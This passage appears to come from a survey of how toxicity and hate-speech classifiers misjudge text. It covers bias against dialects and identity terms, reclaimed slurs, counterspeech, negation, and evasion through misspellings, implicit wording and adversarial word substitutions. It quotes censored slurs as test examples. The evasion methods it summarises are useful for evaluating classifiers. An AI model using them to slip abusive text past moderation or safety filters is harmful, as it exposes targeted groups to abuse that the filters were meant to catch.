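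Newer commercial services have the same weakness. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and to Perspective. They found that the services often relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech, and that they flagged too much harmless content about black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

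This is consistent with HateCheck, where Perspective was about 80% accurate for each of the seven groups. A classifier can be equally accurate across groups and still flag too many harmless sentences about all of them.

### Dialect

Some everyday expressions in African-American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans, contain words that outsiders read as rude. For example, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. The greeting "Wussup, n\*gga!" scored 90%, and its equivalent in general American English scored 7%.

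To measure the effect on a larger scale, Sap and colleagues used a program that estimates a tweet's dialect from its words. Its developers built it from 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with US census data on race. The estimated probability of AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the Davidson collection and 0.35 with the "abusive" label in the Founta collection.

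Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and counted its false positives on tweets held back from training. The classifiers were small neural networks of a type older than BERT.

| Training collection | Label wrongly given | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta | abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The Davidson classifier flagged nearly half of the African American English (AAE) tweets that annotators had not called offensive. This doesn't show up in its overall accuracy, which was higher on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). Annotators had called most of the collection offensive, so a classifier could flag nearly every AAE tweet and usually agree with them. If the annotators were too quick to call AAE offensive, the true false positive rate is even higher.

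When Sap and colleagues applied the Davidson classifier to a separate set of 56 million tweets, it gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. They assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. In another set, users had stated their own race, so the comparison did not depend on a program guessing the dialect. There, tweets by African Americans were about 1.5 times as likely to be labeled "offensive".

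An experiment by Sap and colleagues suggests that one cause is how annotators judge dialect. Crowd workers judged 1,351 tweets, with a different group of workers for each version of the instructions. When workers saw only the tweet, 42.5% of judgements on AAE tweets were that it could offend someone. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect, and to 30.1% when workers were asked to consider the author's likely race. Sap and colleagues note that some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white.

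The pattern extends beyond these two collections. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets and found evidence of racial bias in all of them. Hanu lists both 2019 papers as further reading in Detoxify's model card, but does not report a test of Detoxify on AAE. Detoxify's training comments come from Wikipedia and news sites, where AAE may be rarer than on Twitter, so the 46.3% cannot be assumed to apply to Detoxify. The comments and their labels are public, so anyone can check how often comments containing expressions typical of AAE are labelled toxic.

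The same check is impossible for Perspective. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers on the service, reports that it flags AAE disproportionately, citing studies from 2019 and 2021. The review argues that outsiders can measure this gap but not explain it, because Jigsaw never documented who labelled the comments. Developers who use the score to filter training text also end up removing more AAE.

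### Differences between languages

In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found that Perspective gives German text higher toxicity scores than the same text in English. In late 2023 they scored 1.2 million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, along with English machine translations of the tweets. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. They estimate that a moderator relying on the scores to remove posts would take down about four times as many tweets in German as in translation.

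Nogara and colleagues also translated Italian tweets on the same subject, and the scores hardly changed. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, the median difference between original and translation was 0.085 for German and −0.006 for Italian. This suggests that the German gap is not simply due to translation making rude text sound milder. German Wikipedia summaries also scored high, so the effect is not limited to heated arguments on Twitter.

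Unlike the bias against group names, this fault has no obvious trigger in the wording. Tweets with and without letters such as "ä" and "ö" had similar scores, and two simple classifiers could not predict from a tweet's words whether it would get an abnormal score. In an earlier sample of tweets from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, ten exact score values made up more than 10% of all results, which would be very unlikely if the model worked properly. Nogara and colleagues suspect an internal fault in the model.

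Classifiers can also score abusive text as harmless. The 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues cites a 2021 study in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Differences in a chatbot's toxicity scores across languages may therefore reflect the classifier more than the chatbot. Detoxify's multilingual model supports neither German nor Hindi, and its developer, Unitary, advises against testing it on languages other than the seven it supports.

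### Words that look like slurs or swear words

Some harmless words are spelled exactly like a slur. HateCheck's example is "I had this queer feeling we were being watched", where "queer" means strange. The tokenizer produces the same token for both meanings, so only the surrounding words distinguish them. In Dixon's dataset of Wikipedia comments, "queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, so a classifier trained on them would tend to give text containing the word a higher toxicity score, whichever meaning it has.

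Perspective's identity attack score was correct on 63.3% of HateCheck's 30 harmless homonym sentences, compared with 66.7% for the BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets, 70.0% for the one trained on the Founta tweets and 33.3% for SiftNinja. Perspective got 19 right, only two fewer than the Founta model. If the 30 were a random sample of such sentences, Perspective's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 78%. Röttger and colleagues left homonyms out of the multilingual suite because most of its languages have no direct equivalents.

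Surnames can cause the same confusion. Detoxify's original model uses a version of BERT that converts all text to lower case, so the surname of the sprinter Tyson Gay becomes identical to the word "gay". The unbiased model uses RoBERTa, which keeps capital letters, so it has at least one extra clue for distinguishing the two.

Simple word filters are known to block harmless place names that contain a swear word, such as Scunthorpe in England. Detoxify and the Cardiff model do not search for strings in this way. Their tokenizers may split a rare name into pieces, but they use different tokens for the same letters at the start of a word and in the middle. The models therefore do not automatically treat a name that contains a swear word like the swear word itself, although they may still score rare names unpredictably.

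Asterisks often stand in for real swearing in online comments, so a classifier could learn to treat them as a sign of toxicity, even when a newspaper prints "f\*\*\*" to avoid offending readers. HateCheck cannot measure this, because all its tests of altered spelling use hateful sentences. An evaluator can check by scoring the same harmless sentence with the word in full, with asterisks, and with "[expletive]" in its place.

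### Ordinary vocabulary from particular fields

In some fields, words that often appear in abuse have ordinary technical meanings. A chess commentator says that Black attacks and White is losing. A doctor uses names for parts of the body that are also insults, and a British cook may make a meatball whose name is also an anti-gay slur. The 2020 study of toxicity detectors found that software developers describe their code with some of the harsh words that people use to insult each other.

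Classifiers are likely to struggle with such texts because their training comments contain few of them. Unitary warns that Detoxify may behave unexpectedly on text unlike the Wikipedia and Civil Comments data, since it tested the models mostly on the competitions' own test sets. Dixon and colleagues left the problem of words with many uses to future work, naming "black" and "white" as examples. In Borkan's template test, even version 6 of Perspective scored harmless sentences with "black" somewhat higher than other harmless sentences. The shift was much smaller than for "gay", and the sentences were about people, not chess pieces. Whether such a shift would push a chess commentary over the threshold depends on the other words in it, such as "attack" and "kill".

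Some evidence also suggests that classifiers can handle harsh words in harmless text. HateCheck includes 65 sentences that express strong dislike of objects, many of them food or drink, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". Perspective's identity attack score was correct on 95.4% of them, and the two BERT models on 87.7% and 84.6%. These sentences name no group, which makes them easier for a score designed to detect attacks on groups. Detoxify's unbiased model also gave a low score to the text about violence in Amazon's armed robbery example.

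Whether harmless text is flagged also depends on which labels a tool uses. The unbiased model scores sexually explicit content separately, so a frank medical answer could score high on that label even if its toxicity score is low. A tool that acts on any label would then block the answer.

An evaluator who works in one of these fields can estimate the false positive rate by collecting harmless sentences from it and counting how many cross the threshold. If none of 300 randomly chosen sentences crosses it, the rate for that kind of text is probably below 1%. With only 30 sentences, it could still be close to 10%.

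## Quoted, reclaimed and negated offensive language

A text can contain a hateful sentence without being hateful, because the writer may be quoting the sentence, arguing against it or denying it. Philosophers distinguish using a phrase from mentioning it, and quoting is one way to mention it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with the word "bananas". "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" and a report that Dan said "bananas" both mention it. Similarly, a politician who calls immigrants vermin uses hate speech, and a journalist who reports the remark mentions it.

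Reclaimed slurs, which members of the target group use about themselves, and insults preceded by "not" cause classifiers the same difficulty as mentions, because they also put abusive words into harmless text. The table shows one invented hateful sentence, "Q\*eers are disgusting", in four harmless settings.

| Setting | Sentence | Cue that should change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | "A man on the bus shouted 'q\*eers are disgusting' at my brother." | "A man shouted" and the quotation marks give the words to someone else |
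| Condemned | "Stop telling people that q\*eers are disgusting." | "Stop telling people" shows that the writer objects to the claim |
| Negated | "Q\*eers are not disgusting." | "Not" reverses the claim |
| Reclaimed | "Dinner with my favourite disgusting q\*eers tonight, and I'm the worst of us." | "My favourite" and "us" make the insult affectionate and place the writer in the group |

The words "q\*eers" and "disgusting" appear in all of these sentences and, like swear words, push the score up. Words such as "not", "stop" and "us" occur in both abusive and harmless text, so they are informative only in combination with the phrase they apply to. For example, adding "not" makes "q\*eers are disgusting" harmless but makes "q\*eers are human" hateful.

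Examples that only mention offensive language, such as by quoting it, are rarer than examples that use it, and some have the wrong label. Gligorić and colleagues give a typical question for annotators: does the text contain rude, hateful or disrespectful language? A text that quotes an insult does contain one, so a careful annotator could answer yes.

Sometimes the text alone doesn't show whether offensive language is quoted, reclaimed or negated. People often leave out quotation marks when they write informally, and a reply may make sense only next to the post it answers. Whether a slur is reclaimed depends on who is speaking, and a classifier that scores one text in isolation isn't given that information.

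### HateCheck's harmless contrasts

Several people whom Röttger and colleagues interviewed for HateCheck worried that moderation systems flag users who quote hate in order to criticise it. HateCheck tests this with one group of cases that denounce a hateful phrase by quoting it, such as "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful", and another group that denounce hate without quoting it, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". Two more groups cover negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") and reclaimed slurs. The table gives the share of cases that each system correctly classified as harmless. Perspective's figures are again for identity attack at a threshold of 50% in December 2020.

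| Harmless cases | Number | Perspective | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denouncements that quote hate | 173 | 15.6% | 26.6% | 32.9% | 79.8% |
| Denouncements that refer to hate | 141 | 18.4% | 29.1% | 29.8% | 79.4% |
| Negated hate | 133 | 3.8% | 12.8% | 12.0% | 96.2% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 81 | 28.4% | 39.5% | 33.3% | 18.5% |

Perspective did worse than both BERT models on all four groups, although it was the most accurate system on HateCheck overall. These groups contain fewer than half of the suite's harmless cases but account for about three quarters of Perspective's false positives (447 of 603). Most of its false positives therefore come from hateful wording in a harmless context rather than from swear words or neutral statements about groups of people.

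### Counterspeech written by experts

Gligorić and colleagues tested mention on longer and more natural texts. They studied counterspeech, or replies that oppose hateful or misleading posts. For hate speech, they took pairs of hateful statements and expert replies from two published collections. For misinformation, they used false claims about COVID-19 vaccines from social media, paired with corrections from other users and recruited volunteers.

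The replies repeat language from the statements they oppose. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by a reply and the original statement averaged 3.44 words. Two annotators also read 160 of the texts, half statements and half replies, and found no mentions among the statements and no hateful or misleading uses among the replies.

The table shows the results for hate speech, with the margins of error that Gligorić and colleagues report. ToxiGen HateBERT is a classifier trained on machine-generated hate speech. The three GPT models are general language models from OpenAI that received a definition of hate speech and a question about each text.

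| Classifier | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4% ± 10.0 | 77.8% ± 7.2 |
| Perspective, insult | 4.4% ± 3.9 | 61.1% ± 9.9 |
| Perspective, toxicity | 20.0% ± 7.5 | 36.7% ± 9.2 |
| Perspective, identity attack | 21.1% ± 7.5 | 33.3% ± 9.7 |
| RoBERTa hate speech | 17.8% ± 7.5 | 26.7% ± 8.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 25.6% ± 8.6 | 13.3% ± 7.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% ± 6.1 | 22.2% ± 8.1 |
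| GPT-4 | 8.9% ± 5.0 | 20.0% ± 7.5 |

Perspective's insult score had the lowest false positive rate, but only because it flagged very little, and it missed most of the hate speech. GPT-4 had the lowest average of the false positive and false negative rates. The margins of error are wide because the sample was small. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/90, which suggests about 90 statements and 90 replies, so 20.0% means roughly 18 replies. The true rate for Perspective's toxicity score could plausibly be anywhere from 12.5% to 27.5%, and the order of the systems in the middle of the table could easily change with another sample.

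Gligorić and colleagues also asked the GPT models directly whether each text used or mentioned hateful language. GPT-4 mistook 20.0% of the mentions for uses. It was also more likely to flag these texts as harmful in the main test. Across hate speech and misinformation, it flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misread and 4.5% of the others. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that mistaking mentions for uses leads to errors in moderation, but for GPT-4 the evidence comes mainly from misinformation. On hate speech alone, the rates were 12.5% and 6.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

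Quotation marks did not make GPT-4 less likely to flag a reply, and may have made it more likely. It flagged 28.6% of the hate speech replies with quotation marks and 7.2% of those without. The 28.6% is probably two replies out of seven, but GPT-4 also flagged more of the misinformation replies with quotation marks (25.0% against 9.8%). Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people put quotation marks around the harshest language to distance themselves from it. If so, a text with quotation marks is more likely to be harmless in intent, but also more likely to contain the words that classifiers flag.

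GPT-3.5 Turbo was also more likely to flag text about Jewish people than text about migrants, whether the text defended the group or attacked it. It flagged 14.2% of the replies that defended Jewish people but only 0.4% of those that defended migrants. It also flagged 98% of the hate speech against Jewish people and 54% of the hate speech against migrants.

### Prompts that teach the distinction

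General language models can follow instructions, so Gligorić and colleagues tried explaining the difference between use and mention in the prompt. The prompt defined both terms, stated that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, and included worked examples. It also instructed the model to reason step by step, first deciding whether the text used or mentioned the hateful language.

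With this prompt, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 1.6% of the counterspeech, down from 8.9%, and caught 77.6% of the hate speech, down from 80.0%. On misinformation, wrong flags fell from 10.2% to 4.2%, and the share of false claims caught fell from 92.0% to 89.6%. In the hate speech task, the examples alone reduced wrong flags to 5.0% and the instruction alone to 5.4%, so the full prompt worked better than either part.

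Wrong flags fell by similar proportions for the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it also caught 27% fewer of the false claims than before, a larger drop than the stronger model's. Detoxify and the Cardiff offensive model cannot use this repair because they accept only a text to score, and they would score any instruction placed in front of it as part of that text.

### Why the two studies give different rates

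Perspective's identity attack score flagged 84.4% of HateCheck's denouncements that quote hate, but 21.1% of the expert replies. Its toxicity score flagged almost as many of the replies (20.0%). Because both identity attack figures are for the same attribute, the gap between them must come from the texts, the version of Perspective, or the threshold.

HateCheck's texts differ a great deal from the experts' replies. Its cases average about nine words, and its quoting denouncements repeat a complete hateful phrase, so the phrase can make up half of the text. An expert's reply repeats three or four words and then argues against them. In one 23-word reply from the study, the expert traces the four-word charge that "Jews are born greedy" to medieval stereotypes and says it has nothing to do with how Jewish people handle money. In another, the expert asks what the other person means by "being forced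 fed", which is not offensive by itself. A classifier that reacted only to words would label many of these replies non-toxic.

In *GPT-HATECHECK*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) criticise HateCheck for using simple sentences that do not resemble what people write online, and they use GPT-3.5 to generate more varied cases. However, their printed example for reclaimed slurs, "I love being a proud trans individual!", contains no slur.

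Jigsaw also updated Perspective in 2022, between the two studies. As far as we know, nobody has run both sets of texts through both versions, so we cannot tell how much of the gap is due to the update.

Which rate is more relevant to an evaluator depends on the texts being scored. A chatbot that politely explains why a stereotype is false writes much like the experts. News reports, court records and moderation logs repeat abuse word for word, so they are closer to HateCheck's quoting cases. An evaluator can check whether a quotation alone caused a flag by replacing the quoted words with a neutral placeholder and scoring the text again.

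Hartmann and colleagues found that the commercial services they audited also flag too much counterspeech and too many reclaimed slurs.

### Reclaimed slurs

A slur is reclaimed when members of the group it once insulted use it to express pride, friendship or shared identity. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate such words, distinguishes reclaimed uses from derogatory ones and notes that members of a group can also use a slur to disparage each other. A speaker's membership of the group is therefore not enough to show that a use is reclaimed.

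HateCheck's 81 harmless cases cover five slurs, and accuracy varied enormously between them.

| Slur | Number | Perspective | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n\*gga | 19 | 0% | 89.5% | 0% | 0% |
| f\*g | 16 | 0% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| f\*ggot | 16 | 0% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| q\*eer | 15 | 80% | 0% | 73.3% | 0% |
| b\*tch | 15 | 73.3% | 100% | 93.3% | 100% |

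(The 80% for Perspective follows from its total of 23 correct cases.) Nearly every cell is close to 0% or well above 70%, so the verdict depended mostly on the word itself. The average of 28.4% is not representative of any of the five. The BERT model trained on the Davidson tweets did well on "n\*gga", probably because many of its training tweets contain the word and are labelled "not hateful".

Perspective flagged 71.6% of the reclaimed slurs but only 66.0% of HateCheck's 144 hateful cases with slurs, so it clearly did not separate reclaimed uses from hateful ones. The two sets may contain different mixes of slurs, so the gap does not prove that Perspective is more likely to flag a slur when it is reclaimed.

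*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) tested Detoxify. The researchers collected tweets from people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and selected apparently harmless uses of slurs that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic. They turned these tweets into 109 templates and inserted eight different slurs. Six transgender and non-binary annotators then judged whether each text would be harmful if a member of the group had written it, and if an outsider had.

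The annotators judged 15.5% of the texts harmful if the author belonged to the group and 82.4% harmful if the author was an outsider. Detoxify gives a text the same score in both cases, so when the annotators' judgment changes with the author, Detoxify must be wrong in one of the two cases. When the texts were assumed to be by outsiders, it missed more than half of the harmful ones (a recall of 0.47).

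In 464 of the texts, the annotators agreed that the wording, such as "some of us", showed that the author was a member of the group. On these texts, Detoxify had a precision of 0.04, meaning that about 96 of every 100 texts it flagged were harmless, and a recall of 0.60. Perspective had a precision of 0.08 and a recall of 0.47. Precision was bound to be low because so few of these texts were harmful. The published rates are consistent with 15 harmful texts. If that is the number, Detoxify flagged roughly 200 of the 449 harmless texts, a false positive rate of 40% to 50%, and Perspective's rate would be a little under 20%.

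These figures are direct evidence that Detoxify can fail to account for clear signs that the author is friendly. They do not measure how often it flags reclaimed slurs in general, because the templates came from tweets that Detoxify had already scored as toxic. This selection also makes the comparison with Perspective unfair to Detoxify. Dorn and colleagues describe the model as based on RoBERTa and trained on data from several Jigsaw competitions, which fits Detoxify's unbiased model. They did not test the Cardiff offensive model, which could be correct to flag a reclaimed slur under OLID's profanity rule.

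*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many such texts have no single correct label. Chance and colleagues asked 21 annotators to judge 300 texts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word, 100 for each. Each annotator belonged to a community that has reclaimed the word they judged. They said whether they would want a moderation system to report each text as hate speech, first if the author belonged to the community and then if the author did not. Chance and colleagues compared the share who said yes with Perspective's identity attack score.

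| Slur | Average gap, author in the community | Average gap, author outside it |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perspective's scores for texts containing the n-word were close to what annotators wanted if the author was an outsider, but far from what they wanted if the author was Black. It gave none of the 100 texts a score below 0.40. Perspective did much better on the b-word, which appears in advertising and restaurant names. In one text that it misjudged, the author was paraphrasing a song by the rapper Noname, which only someone who knew the lyrics would recognise.

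The annotators also disagreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was at most 0.33 on any question, and between 0.05 and 0.18 on whether and how the slur was reclaimed. The annotators in Dorn's study agreed far more often, on 83% of the texts when they assumed the author was a member of the group. Dorn and colleagues had given them a detailed definition of harm, whereas Chance and colleagues deliberately provided no training. Both studies recruited a small number of annotators through organisations for AI researchers, so neither group can represent a whole community.

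Attempts to fix this by giving the classifier information about the author have not worked well so far. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) describe their entry to a competition on reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. They trained a model to detect signs that the author of a text belongs to the LGBTQ+ community, then combined it with a hate speech classifier. The combination performed about as well as an ordinary BERT model without the extra information.

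### Negation

Perspective had its worst result on HateCheck with negation, which should be the easiest of the four settings because the cue is usually a single word next to the phrase it reverses. It flagged 96.2% of harmless sentences such as "No [group] deserves to die", and 96.4% of hateful sentences that contain a negation, such as "[group] lives do not matter". One would expect such similar rates from a classifier that ignores the negation and reacts to the topic.

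In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues inserted "not" into nine toxic comments, and the comments still received high toxicity scores. In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) repeated the test on a larger scale. They took comments from Jigsaw's 2019 competition, used a profanity filter and Perspective's scores to find the words that contributed most to each comment's toxicity, and put "not" in front of them. This produced two sets, of 382 and 418 comments, all of which they counted as harmless. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective classified 0.3% of each set correctly, or about one comment per set.

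Alexiou and Mertoguno then tried to repair the scores without changing Perspective. Their most successful method treats "not" like the NOT of formal logic. A program splits the comment into segments and finds those that a negation affects. Perspective scores each segment separately. If a negated segment has a toxicity score *T* above 0.5, the program replaces it with 1 − *T*. It then averages the scores of all the segments, giving longer segments more weight:

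new score = *w*₁*T*₁ + *w*₂(1 − *T*₂) + …

Here each weight *w* is the segment's share of the words in the comment, and the second segment contains a negated toxic phrase. In the paper's example, a comment about climate change ends "you are not an idiot". Perspective scores the whole comment 0.8 and the segment "not an idiot" 0.932. Subtracting the segment's score from 1 reverses it to 0.068, and the weighted average for the comment falls to about 0.1.

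A variant estimates the weights by sending Perspective extra queries instead of counting words. These two versions classified 82% to 87% of the comments correctly, while simpler formulas for combining the reversed scores reached 58% to 76%. Replacing each negated word with its opposite from a thesaurus classified only 37% to 42% correctly, partly because many swear words have no opposite.

The repair's success is less certain than these percentages suggest. Both test sets contain only negated comments labelled harmless, so a program that scored every text zero would be 100% accurate. The results therefore do not show how much real abuse the repair would let through. In "You're not just an idiot, you're a liar", for example, reversing the score of "not just an idiot" would hide an insult. Some labels are also doubtful, since a comment with several insults can stay hostile when "not" is added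 before only two of them.

The date of the tests is also unclear. The paper appeared in February 2026, but the web pages it cites date from April 2022 or earlier, so the results may apply to an older version of Perspective.

Alexiou and Mertoguno also trained two classifiers on the 2019 competition data, which gave the negated climate comment toxicity scores of 0.75 and 0.81. Detoxify's unbiased model was trained on data from the same competition, so it is worth testing on negated sentences, although its results could differ.

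### Training on contrasting examples

Röttger and colleagues suggest that classifiers would improve with more training examples of negated hate, reclaimed slurs and counterspeech. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) offers some support. Its test in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, pairs 72 sentences that use a slur against women with 72 that condemn its use. The same placeholder replaces the slur in every sentence, so a classifier can rely only on the surrounding words. Simple statistical classifiers trained on such pairs learned from phrases that mean "don't say" or "wrong", and the best one classified both sentences correctly in 82% of pairs. It flagged none of the 72 condemnations but missed 14 of the 72 abusive sentences.

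A model may not be able to apply what it learns this way to other kinds of text. In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) took BERT models trained on the Davidson or Founta tweets and trained them further on HateCheck cases, leaving out some groups of tests each time. The models improved on a missing group if the training included a related one, such as hateful negation when harmless negation was left out. When the training left out a whole class of tests, such as all those involving negation, the models did not improve on that class.

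The extra training also made the models worse at classifying ordinary tweets. For example, annotators had labelled a tweet that called people "hipster f\*ggots" as hateful. The model trained on the Davidson collection gave this tweet a 97.9% probability of hate before the extra training and 0.2% afterwards.

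## Misspellings and rewording that lower the score

Hostile text can also get a low score because the writer spells the hostile words unusually or uses no words that the classifier associates with abuse. An evaluator who reads only flagged text will never see these false negatives.

### Misspelt words

A reader usually recognises an insult with two letters swapped, but the tokenizer may have no entry for the new spelling. It then splits the word into shorter pieces that also occur in many harmless words. For example, "disgutsing" might become "dis", "gu" and "tsing". During fine-tuning, the classifier learned to raise the score for "disgusting", not for these pieces, so it has to identify the word from their combination. It can do this only if similar misspellings were common enough in the training texts.

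*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), by Hosseini and colleagues, found that an early version of Perspective gave most misspelt words the same toxicity score as random words, 34%.

HateCheck has five groups of hateful cases with altered spelling. The table compares them with HateCheck's three groups of plainly worded hate, such as "I hate [group]", and with a group of implicit cases discussed in the next part. It gives the share of cases that each system classified as hateful. Perspective's figures are from December 2020 and are for identity attack at a threshold of 50%.

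| Hateful cases | Number | Perspective | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, Founta tweets | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded, normal spelling | 420 | 97.6% | 89.5% | 85.2% | 6.0% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 133 | 88.7% | 69.9% | 58.6% | 11.3% |
| Spaces missing between words | 141 | 80.1% | 68.1% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| Letters missing | 140 | 74.3% | 59.3% | 47.9% | 0% |
| Spaces added within words | 173 | 74.0% | 43.9% | 37.6% | 22.5% |
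| Digits in place of letters | 173 | 68.2% | 48.0% | 43.9% | 16.2% |
| Implicit, normal spelling | 140 | 85.0% | 71.4% | 61.4% | 0% |

Altered spelling accounts for 30% of HateCheck's hateful cases but about two thirds of those that Perspective missed (179 of 268). The first row is only a rough baseline, because some of the misspelt sentences are threats or contain profanity. The results may also overstate how well the classifiers recognise misspelt hostile words. In Röttger and colleagues' printed examples, the group's name is spelt normally, and Perspective flagged nearly half of HateCheck's positive statements about groups. It could therefore have flagged some of the misspelt sentences because of the name alone.

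Letter swaps do not always lower accuracy. In Multilingual HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues tested them in eight languages, again on Cardiff's general Twitter model. In all eight, the model was about 1 to 13 percentage points more accurate on sentences with swapped letters than on normally spelt expressions of strong dislike.

Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested Detoxify in *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*. They took equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments from Jigsaw's data, altered both kinds in the same nine ways, and kept altered comments that had got past a detector. Seven of the alterations change the spelling or form of words, and two put unrelated text in front of the comment. Half of the comments are toxic, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The averages in the last two columns are calculated from the published results.

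| Classifier | Unaltered comments | Altered words (7 kinds) | Added text (2 kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, original | 89.5% | 59.6% | 73.8% |
| Detoxify, unbiased | 85.8% | 51.8% | 79.4% |
| Detoxify, multilingual | 87.1% | 60.9% | 74.3% |
| Perspective | 87.4% | 64.6% | 65.4% |

Detoxify's unbiased model did little better than guessing on each of the seven kinds of altered words. Kang and colleagues selected comments that had already fooled a detector, so these figures do not measure how often an ordinary misspelling lowers Detoxify's score. They measure only accuracy, which counts missed abuse and false alarms together. The figures for unaltered comments may be too high, since Detoxify may have been trained on some of them.

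Real misspellings probably do less damage than alterations chosen to fool a classifier. *NoisyHate* (2023) argues that machine-made misspellings differ from those people write, and proposes testing on the ones people write. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) tested Perspective on spellings collected from human writing. Perspective's precision fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when a quarter of each sentence was altered at random, and to 0.82 when half was. When the researchers searched for the most effective alterations, precision fell to 0.12.

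None of these studies tested the Cardiff offensive model. It was pretrained on millions of tweets, so its training data should include more informal spelling than RoBERTa's, but it is not known whether this helps.

### Hostility in ordinary words

A hostile sentence may contain no slur, swear word or insult. HateCheck's implicit cases include "[group] belong in a zoo", in which each word is harmless on its own. To detect the hostility, a classifier has to combine the group's name with the knowledge that zoos are for animals and that comparing people to animals is degrading. Training on comments where a few words predict most of the labels does little to teach it such combinations.

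Perspective still classified 85.0% of these cases correctly, compared with 97.6% of the plainly worded ones. Cardiff's multilingual model scored between 52.1% and 85.0% on the equivalent cases, depending on the language. General language models can do better; *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) reports 89.0% to 98.6% across 11 languages. All these figures cover only hateful sentences, so a system could also score highly by flagging almost everything.

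Perspective did much worse on ToxiGen, a larger collection of statements about minority groups that GPT-3 generated, many of them hostile without using slurs. One hostile statement is that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. Hartmann and colleagues found in 2024 that Perspective missed 75.4% of the toxic ToxiGen statements, Microsoft's service missed 63.9%, and Amazon's missed 51.9%. Perspective missed 20.9% of the toxic texts from Civil Comments and 55% on a collection of human-written posts with implied stereotypes.

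A difference of this size can reverse a comparison between language models. Suppose two chatbots each produce 100 hostile replies, one in the style of Civil Comments and the other in the style of ToxiGen. At these miss rates, Perspective would flag about 79 replies from the first and 25 from the second. If the second chatbot produced 200 hostile replies instead, Perspective would flag about 49, so it would still look safer than the first despite producing twice as many.

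Perspective had an AUC of 82.9% on the ToxiGen statements, so it usually scored toxic statements higher than harmless ones, but most of the toxic ones stayed below the threshold. It flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements, which suggests that a lower threshold would have caught more of the toxic ones with a modest increase in false positives.

Lowering the threshold helps less when a classifier ranks toxic and non-toxic text almost at random. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) tested several models on covert toxicity, such as microaggressions. An earlier classifier called Toxic-BERT had an AUC of 0.520, barely better than guessing. (Unitary uses the same name for a Detoxify model on Hugging Face, which may not be the same model.) Jigsaw's new models reached only 0.604 and 0.607, even after further training on the task. Some of the difficulty may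 come from the labels, since people can disagree about whether a remark is a microaggression.

Text written by language models can be hard to classify for the same reason. *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023) measured how often classifiers, including Perspective, miss implicitly toxic replies from a language model. Existing classifiers were too unreliable on these replies to provide the correct labels, so the researchers hired three people to judge each one.

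### Word substitutions by an attacker with full access

Replacing a word with another ordinary word can also change a classifier's label. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) trained BERT and RoBERTa separately on comments from Jigsaw's 2019 competition and on ToxiGen. They then attacked the four classifiers with full access to each one's parameters, which lets an attacker calculate which changes to a text would affect the score most instead of guessing. In one example, replacing "observations" with "terms" in a comment that calls people imbeciles made a classifier label it non-toxic.

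| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary texts, half of them toxic | Attacks that worked, out of 7,400 | Accuracy on the texts where the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 78.4% | 5,026 (67.9%) | 0.06% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 79.9% | 2,415 (32.6%) | 0.21% |
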